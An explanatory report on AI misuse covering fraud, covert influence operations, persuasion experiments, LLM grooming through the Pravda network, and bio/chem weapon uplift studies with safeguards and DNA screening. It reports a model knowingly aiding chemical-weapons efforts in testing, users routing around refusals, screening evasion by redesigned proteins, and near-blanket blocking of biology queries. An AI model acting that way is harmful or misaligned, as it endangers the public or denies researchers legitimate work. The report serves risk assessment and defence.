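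British fraud figures have no category for AI. Payment fraud cost £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4%, and losses from transfers that victims made themselves rose 19% to £576 million. The consumer group Which? may be right to blame advances in AI for making scams more sophisticated, but victims lost slightly more through such transfers in 2021, £583 million, before ChatGPT existed. Some of the losses recorded in 2025 also came from scams that began earlier, since victims can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was fake.

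### Faster scams or new scammers?

Janus, who works for an AI security company, argues that almost anyone can now run a sophisticated campaign with "no skills required". British payment firms, however, have the informal impression that fraud is becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026).

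The compounds support the payment firms' view, because they added AI to a method that already worked. But even there, AI widened the choice of victims. A worker who speaks only Chinese can now court someone in Italian or Arabic, which used to require a colleague who knew the language. The experiments also partly support Janus, since AI writes better messages than a beginner.

For now, AI has made fraud much easier to attempt than to profit from. A beginner with a good message still needs bank accounts to receive the money, and a chatbot doesn't provide them. UK Finance's members disrupted more than 12,000 money mules in 2025, so criminals have to keep replacing the accounts they use. A lone fraudster can hire launderers, but has to find them, trust them and share the takings.

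That could change if criminals also used AI to open accounts. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, warn that criminals already use deepfakes to get past identity checks. They also report that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose 62% in 2025. UK Finance counted only 7% more successful transfer scams. Attempts would rise faster than successes if scam messages became easier to produce, but the same pattern would appear if institutions got better at detecting attempts.

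Established syndicates may gain more than beginners, because they already have money launderers. If AI became cheaper than trafficked labour, the division in Myanmar could keep its 40 senior staff and do without the other 260. It would no longer need a compound that police can raid, or workers who might escape and describe what they saw.

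## Does AI make disinformation more effective?

A scammer needs to fool only one person, but a government spreading disinformation (deliberate falsehoods) usually needs to fool thousands. AI has made disinformation cheaper to produce, and in experiments it changes people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. But most known covert campaigns that used AI reached few people, and nobody has shown that any of them changed an election result.

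According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign disinformation campaigns, but it remains unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion. DiResta distinguishes between cost, reach and persuasion, which warnings about AI and disinformation often conflate.

### Cheaper content

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its content may be false, or it may be opinion or genuine news posted under a false identity. One person can now fill dozens of websites, which used to take a team of writers. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write articles and give real ones a political slant. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and backed different political sides, apparently depending on who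 was paying. In Bangladesh, a single operator's program produced at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024.

Filling a website was already cheap for some campaigns, though, because copying real scholarship costs even less than using AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a website that presents itself as a community of experts in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. Fortune (2026) found that one listed expert didn't know the site was using her name and that others had died before it existed. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank.

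Another Russian operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people to do its research. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the recruits apparently did not know who they were working for, and much of what the centre published was their own work. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but they relied on people for credibility.

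Large operations also still require substantial resources. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the wider Chinese effort as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained".

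### How far the content travels

Investigators commonly measure reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 before joining OpenAI. In Category One, content stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond the operation's own community. Category Two content is usually on several platforms but still hasn't reached a wider audience. Category Three content has begun to reach genuine users on several platforms, and Category Four content has appeared in the mainstream media. The top two categories require celebrities to spread the content, or governments to react to it.

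The ratings below come from Anthropic, OpenAI's account of the Burke Institute, and two other OpenAI publications, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

| Operation | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts criticising US tariffs and technology policy | Little or no engagement with most posts | One |
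| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Confined to fake accounts and local influencers | One |
| French agency's news sites | Little engagement | Two |
| Burke Institute campaign | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each, few views elsewhere | Low Three |
| Campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some articles in regional news outlets | Low Four |
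| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily FM radio broadcasts | Four |

A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. The Argentine campaign ranks above the Burke Institute because regional outlets published some of its articles, although its own Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers. The scale tracks where content spread and doesn't measure how many people believed it.

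Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators produce more and translate better, but didn't solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people in a credible way. The 2026 cases fit this well. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, through radio and television stations that had audiences before they had AI. Iranian operators relied on other people's audiences, inventing seven Western journalists and producing nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The security firm Recorded Future similarly concluded in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) that AI had improved Iran's influence work without changing the strategy behind it.

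These cases can't show that AI-assisted operations usually fail. Developers often catch an operation while its operators are still building it, before it can reach an audience. As with cyberattacks, developers also miss operators who run open-weight models themselves, an approach that OpenAI says China's strategy for such campaigns emphasises. The table may leave out the most competent operators.

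### What a conversation with AI does to opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

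The 9.4 points are an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 9.4 points, or one person in five might have moved by 47 while the rest stayed where they were.

The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 points |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 points |
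| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 points |

The small effect of personal information is surprising, because many people fear that AI will find the argument that will persuade each voter. Tailoring helped far more in the phishing experiments. A phishing email has to look relevant before anyone will click, whereas the participants here had already agreed to talk.

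A propagandist wouldn't need the largest model either. The researchers had a small open-weight model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

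The experiment suggests that lies don't persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims. A campaign could therefore spread many falsehoods without intending to, and a dishonest one could persuade people just as well with carefully selected facts, which no fact-checker would flag.

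People are poor at catching the errors. In a later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### AI against professional persuaders

The same experiments compared AI with debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters had good reasons to try hard, since they chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for a £1,000 prize.

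| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 12.9 points |

During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

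The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume rather than rhetorical skill. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

AI also affected how much people gave to charity. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, participants gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity got people to give about 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested AI on real British petitions, with models that hid their aim. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point to earlier research in which effects on opinion and on action were unrelated,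 and conversations full of information were less effective at prompting action.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later research, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A conversation in the week before an election could therefore affect the vote much more than one months earlier.

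### Would it work outside an experiment?

Sceptics think attention and demand limit the effect of disinformation. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that the internet already holds far more falsehoods than anyone could read, and that people mostly consume the ones that suit what they already believe. If so, using AI to produce more or better disinformation would change little.

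The *Science* study offers some indirect support for this. Participants who only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved by about 7 points. Real political messages rarely have an effect that large, because most people scroll past them. If a paid experiment exaggerates the effect of a short text, it probably exaggerates the effect of a long conversation too.

The counterargument is that conversations persuade people more than broadcast messages do. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. Before AI, labour also limited how many conversations a campaign could hold. A million conversations of 14 minutes, the median in the later experiments, would take about 233,000 hours, or roughly 130 people working for a year. A large state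 could afford to hire them, but a small group would need AI to hold that many conversations.

The two arguments are easier to compare with a simple formula:

average shift across all voters = share of voters reached × average shift among those reached

In this table, 12.9 points comes from the experiments and the other inputs are invented.

| Method | Share of voters reached | Shift among those reached | Average shift across all voters |
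|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts that hold long chats | 0.1% | 12.9 points | 0.01 points |
| An advertisement | 50% | 0.1 points | 0.05 points |
| A slanted chatbot that people already use | 3% | 12.9 points | 0.39 points |

The fake accounts are 129 times as persuasive as the advertisement but still achieve less, because hardly anyone talks to them. The sceptics are right about an operator who has to find an audience, but their argument is weaker for a popular chatbot, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to one every week. Its maker has by far the best opportunity to influence them, although users might notice if it argued as hard as the chatbots in the experiments.

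Disinformation operators have started to use AI to hold conversations. Anthropic linked one case to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. An AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. The operators didn't need to find an audience, because the activist's contacts already trusted him. The experiments used strangers, so they may underestimate the effect of such impersonation.

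The group's agents also kept shared files of instructions, approved sources and banned words. That is a step towards what researchers call an AI swarm, a large group of AI-run accounts that divide work and adapt to one another's results. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics managed about 1,000 fake accounts, which each behaved normally for a while before joining a campaign. But accounts that mostly talk to one another can look like a movement without persuading anybody, and Anthropic found no sign that the platform's content had spread to real communities.

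### Planting falsehoods in what chatbots read

An operator who can't build a popular chatbot may try to influence an existing one. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs) trained on web pages, and many also search the web while answering. Someone who publishes enough pages might therefore get a false story into a chatbot's answers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

The main suspect is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites researchers who think the network is aimed at chatbots rather than people. The network has published up to 23,000 articles a day, compared with about 6,000 in 2024, according to Pulse-Z.

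Estimates of the Pravda network's influence on chatbots differ greatly. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the falsehoods in 33.55% of answers, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. A study in a Harvard journal put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

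The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. If a false story is so obscure that only the Pravda network has written about it, a chatbot that searches the web will find nothing else. On a well-covered subject, a few thousand copied articles compete with reporting from every major newspaper. NewsGuard's figure therefore overstates the risk to an ordinary user asking about the war in Ukraine. Reliable reporting on neglected subjects would be a good defence.

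In July, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers had found mainstream chatbots still citing Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. Developers can fairly easily block a known outlet from a chatbot's search results, but it is harder to remove what a model has already learned or to recognise the same article on a new website.

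### Elections

Foreign operators used AI before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. Anthropic found that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had used Claude to produce articles and had amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Several outlets then repeated the material, which made it seem independently confirmed. One Telegram post that matched Claude's output had about 2,000 views. Sandu's party kept its majority, but this doesn't prove the campaign had no effect. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would miss a shift of half a point, which can decide a close election.

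Other hidden campaigns are domestic. The Kenyan posts, which also attacked the opposition before the 2027 election, seem to have come from a local operator who used the same method to advertise shops. In January 2024 an American political consultant used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden in phone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters to discourage them from voting in a primary. The voters did not know who was behind the call or that the voice was fake.

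Ordinary campaign advertising is different because voters can usually see who paid for it, even when it does not disclose its use of AI. In October 2025 the US Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, spoke words that he had really said to a reporter. It carried a small label identifying it as AI-generated. Such a video can mislead people about how somebody spoke or what they meant, but rivals and journalists know whom to hold responsible. Labelling AI content would help with advertisements that do not disclose their use of AI, but it would do little about a Russian article published under a false name, because the deception there is about who is speaking.

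### Labels and warnings

Labels also work only if the people making the content cooperate. Some cameras and AI tools attach a signed record, called provenance data, that shows where an image or video came from and how it was edited. A news organisation can use this record to prove that its footage is genuine, but someone spreading disinformation can strip it out by taking a screenshot, or use a tool that never adds it. Plain text is even easier to disguise. OpenAI caught operators removing the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT, which in one case garbled the published article.

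Even an accurate label may not make people more sceptical. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which telling readers that AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive. Warnings about a chatbot's intentions look more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warning participants before a model tried to change their beliefs offered some protection. Some participants received a general warning, and in one experiment others were told about that model's particular motives.

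Suspicion can also make people less receptive to accurate information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Each held a view that conflicted with the consensus among academic economists, and ChatGPT tried to correct it. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was biased against their party. An operator who can't get voters to believe a lie might therefore still benefit from convincing them that every chatbot is biased against their party.

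## Can AI help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

Fraud and disinformation consist largely of words, which AI can produce directly, but someone has to physically make and release a biological or chemical weapon, so good advice is only part of what an attacker needs. AI already helps untrained people answer biology questions and write plausible plans. In the largest public trial of laboratory work, AI did not make novices significantly more likely to succeed, but the novices used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

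### From intent to attack

An attacker has to get through several stages, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt.

| Stage | What it takes | What a chatbot can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Written knowledge and realistic judgement | Explanations, summaries of research, criticism of a plan |
| Materials | Ingredients, equipment and a place to work | Advice, but not the goods |
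| Production | Practised hands, and the ability to see what went wrong | Instructions, and help with problems the user can describe |
| Delivery | Getting a harmful product to the victims | Advice, with little public evidence of how much it helps |

A person can't learn hands-on skill entirely by reading, because it is partly tacit, meaning that people who have it can't fully put it into words. A recipe may say to knead the dough until it is elastic, but someone who has never felt elastic dough won't know when to stop. Laboratory work requires many such judgements, and a mistake may not show until days later.

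### Planning exercises

*Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, describes the best-known early test, which measured only planning. Teams of experts played malicious groups plotting a hypothetical attack, some with only the internet and others with the internet and a language model. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

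Walsh (2024) warned against treating RAND's result as conclusive. RAND had recruited 15 groups of three people, and each group wrote a joint plan, so there were only about 15 results to compare rather than 45. With so few, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models were several generations behind today's.

Later planning trials did find differences. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, collects the human trials since 2023. It reports that Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios compare the scores of people's written plans. They don't mean that an attack would be 2.53 times as likely to work,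 since a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that would make the attack fail.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on production comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

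For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use, and the stockroom list included some they didn't need. The judges didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the success rate to 13%, a trial of this size would more likely than not have shown no significant difference.

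The partial results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3% succeeded. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not originally planned this pooled analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

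### Why test scores overstate help at the bench

A model can outperform experts on test questions and still be of limited use to a beginner. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But whoever writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed the problem and picked out the relevant facts, while a beginner may not realise that a cloudy dish means something is wrong.

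Beginners also struggle to recognise bad advice. In the laboratory trial, models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show the physical technique. The participants with AI also found it less helpful as the weeks went by.

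The results for computer-based work were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on some of the tests. If that gain had carried over fully to the laboratory, Hong's pooled estimate should have been near four, but anything above 2.6 looks unlikely.

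The 57 participants in the computer study did different tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy took the written tests over two months. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each. The written results therefore depend heavily on ten people. The models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the best results from them.

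AISI reported a similar gain in late 2025. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Success in the lab is more worrying than a test score, but measuring how much AI helped requires knowing how many novices would have succeeded without it, as five people did in Hong's trial.

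| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 groups of three | Planning | No measurable change in risk |
| Anthropic laboratory trial, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |

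### What late 2026 adds

The newest evaluations show that models give better advice, but not whether that advice would help a struggling beginner succeed in the lab. The most detailed is the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

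Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, though it says nobody can be fully confident either way. It judges that the model falls short of the higher threshold. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, the score for saving them meaningful time and filling gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

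In a related exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Only two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell their teams from the other three. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. AI evidently helped trained biologists work outside their field, at least on paper.

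The model helped less when users could not judge its answers. Reviewers found guessed quantities and errors of a factor of ten or more. Its answers also dismissed real obstacles, then changed when someone challenged them. People with the right knowledge caught such errors, while others carried them forward. When Anthropic's staff scientists tried to design a mass-casualty weapon with the model, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

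Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, and it decides what its thresholds mean. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, put that model below the higher threshold too, but called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning exercise from November 2026 that compared novices using the company's new model, Beam, with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The internet alone is no longer a realistic baseline once people can download a capable model. Outside experts helped write a marking scheme with 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has only just begun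 laboratory trials for more capable models.

Hong's trial therefore remains the main public evidence about hands-on laboratory work, even though the models it used are more than a year old. Its participants were also the people with the most to learn. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that scientists from adjacent fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Both groups can already handle the equipment and recognise a bad answer.

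Some evidence suggests that AI can help skilled people with real experiments. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test GPT-5 on a harmless and very common laboratory procedure. The model proposed changes, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and the procedure became 79 times as efficient. That gain is much larger than any found in trials with novices, but it came from one procedure carried out by professionals.

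### Suspicious use

No public evidence links AI to a completed biological attack. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons but that the outcome he feared had not occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*.

The most concrete cases come from Anthropic, which disclosed five in September. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes scientists who used Claude for work on dangerous viruses and toxins, including a group tied to a military research institute. When Claude refused to help that group, the group took its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards. None of the cases involved Anthropic's strongest models.

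Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the cases could not establish any link to a state weapons programme. There were good reasons to study the pathogens because they were already public health threats, and armies also fund research to protect their own troops. Some of the scientists had hidden their location to get access to Claude, which might indicate a secret programme or just that they were in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Intent is much harder to judge in this kind of research than in computer crime, because people rarely have an innocent reason to break into a stranger's network.

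### Biological design tools

A chatbot learns mainly from text and answers in text, so a beginner can use it. A biological design tool learns from DNA sequences or the shapes of proteins, and produces new sequences or predictions about how they will behave. A cancer researcher might use one to generate a thousand proteins that could stick to a tumour, then test the best candidates in a laboratory. A beginner would struggle to specify the problem, choose between the candidates or test them.

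Chatbots could therefore increase the number of people capable of causing harm, whereas design tools are more likely to extend what skilled people can do. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, used a design tool to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They had kept viruses that infect humans out of the tool's training data. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. This showed that AI can design a functioning virus, but somebody still has to make and test the designs, and most fail.

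The distinction is becoming less sharp because language models can now operate design tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests in which the model had to design proteins with specialised tools, train such tools from published research and write code for a laboratory robot. On three of four knowledge benchmarks, the model scored higher than every model SecureBio had tested before. OpenAI has also adapted a language model for biology, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and rates its biological and chemical capability as High, the second-highest level.

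If a chatbot can choose the right tool, run it and explain the output, a moderately trained person might do design work that used to require a specialist. The designs would still need to be tested in a lab. Robots could do more of that testing, but someone would have to own or rent them, supply the materials and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

### Chemical weapons

A small amount of a contagious pathogen could start an epidemic, but a chemical can hurt only the people it reaches, so the size of a chemical attack depends on how much the attacker can make and deliver. This makes controls on materials especially useful, because someone who needs a large quantity has to buy, store and handle it, and others could notice at each step.

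Someone who learns the chemistry from a chatbot still has to obtain the ingredients, some of which are restricted. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires governments to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors. National laws add licences, limits on sales and duties to report suspicious orders. Many ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, so governments can't simply ban them, and much depends on sellers noticing when a customer has no plausible use for them.

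These controls work better against lone attackers than against states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis of biological weapons that concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker. A state can mostly get around such limits, so other countries have to deter it. The same reasoning applies to chemical weapons, perhaps more strongly, since many states have their own chemical industry.

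Design tools exist for chemistry too. In 2022 a small American drug company reported that it had reversed the goal of software it normally used to avoid toxic molecules. The software proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. The researchers made none of them, so they could not say how many would have been stable, practical to produce or as toxic as predicted. Most attackers wouldn't need a new poison, because the hard part is making and delivering a known one.

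Most of the human trials concern biology, so we have less evidence on how much chatbots help with chemistry. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. Two thought its help was comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. A split among three people may reflect the questions they chose or the answers they expected as much as the model.

Refusals are not always reliable either. SOFX reports that Claude Opus 4.6 knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons in pre-release testing, although Anthropic judged the overall risk of catastrophe from the behaviour it was studying to be very low. Such help shows that the safeguards failed, but not whether it would have been useful.

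### Screening orders for DNA

Biology's version of a materials control is the screening of DNA orders. Researchers routinely send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the sequence with a database of genes from dangerous organisms. A specialist reviews any close match and may ask the customer to explain the order.

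Comparing sequences works well for copies of known genes, but a design tool can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported a test of this problem in *Science*. They used freely available tools to create about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers, and ran them through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of the variants.

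The team treated the weakness like a software flaw, privately warning governments and screening companies and helping to develop fixes before publishing. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. The remaining 3% matter less than they might seem, because an attacker couldn't easily tell which redesigned proteins still worked without making and testing them.

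Screening works only if the company receiving the order does it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens voluntarily, are usually said to make about 80% of the world's custom genes. A malicious customer has a reason to seek out the companies that make the other 20%, so those companies pose a larger risk than their market share suggests. This is the main argument for making screening compulsory.

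The law has moved slowly. Britain's October 2024 guidance recommends screening customers and orders. It remains voluntary, according to EconoTimes, though the government has kept the option of making it mandatory. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member states must approve before it takes effect.

In 2024 the Biden administration wrote rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. The rules did not apply to companies selling to anyone else. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and the officials missed the deadline. In September 2026 Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American biosecurity.

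### The precautions of May 2025

Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it knew whether the model needed them. Its *System card* (2025) lists the evidence, including planning trials, expert testing, virology questions and attempts to design DNA orders that would escape screening. The results did not prove that the model could help a novice build a weapon, but Anthropic couldn't rule it out.

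That was enough to require stronger protections under Anthropic's own policy, which applies them if a model reaches a danger threshold or if the company has not yet determined that it is safely below one. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to act, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Anthropic also wanted to develop and test the protections before they became essential, and it could relax them later if further tests showed that the model was less dangerous than feared.

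Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures in full. They guard against both misuse and theft of the model. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. They are meant to stop long chains of assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, which it then retrains using the findings.

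More than 100 security controls protect the model's parameters, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which makes a large model slow to steal. If the parameters took up one terabyte, a thief sending ten megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to copy them. At one megabyte a second, it would take more than 11 days, giving the company much longer to notice.

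OpenAI soon reasoned the same way. It treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High risk in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives all three models in that family the same rating, including the cheapest.

Blocking questions that could help someone make a weapon can also hinder medical research, where the same questions come up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, explaining that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the blocks by about 85% two months later, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic takes another approach with its more capable Mythos 5.2,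 giving access only to vetted organisations (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

### Is practical skill the real bottleneck?

Sceptics of such precautions can point to Hong's trial, in which about 95% of participants with AI failed to complete the core tasks, despite having a good laboratory, unfiltered models, eight weeks and no need to hide. A real attacker would face worse conditions and a harder job, including delivery, which the trial left out. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives this view some support, since its biological attacks in the 1990s failed even though it had money and trained scientists.

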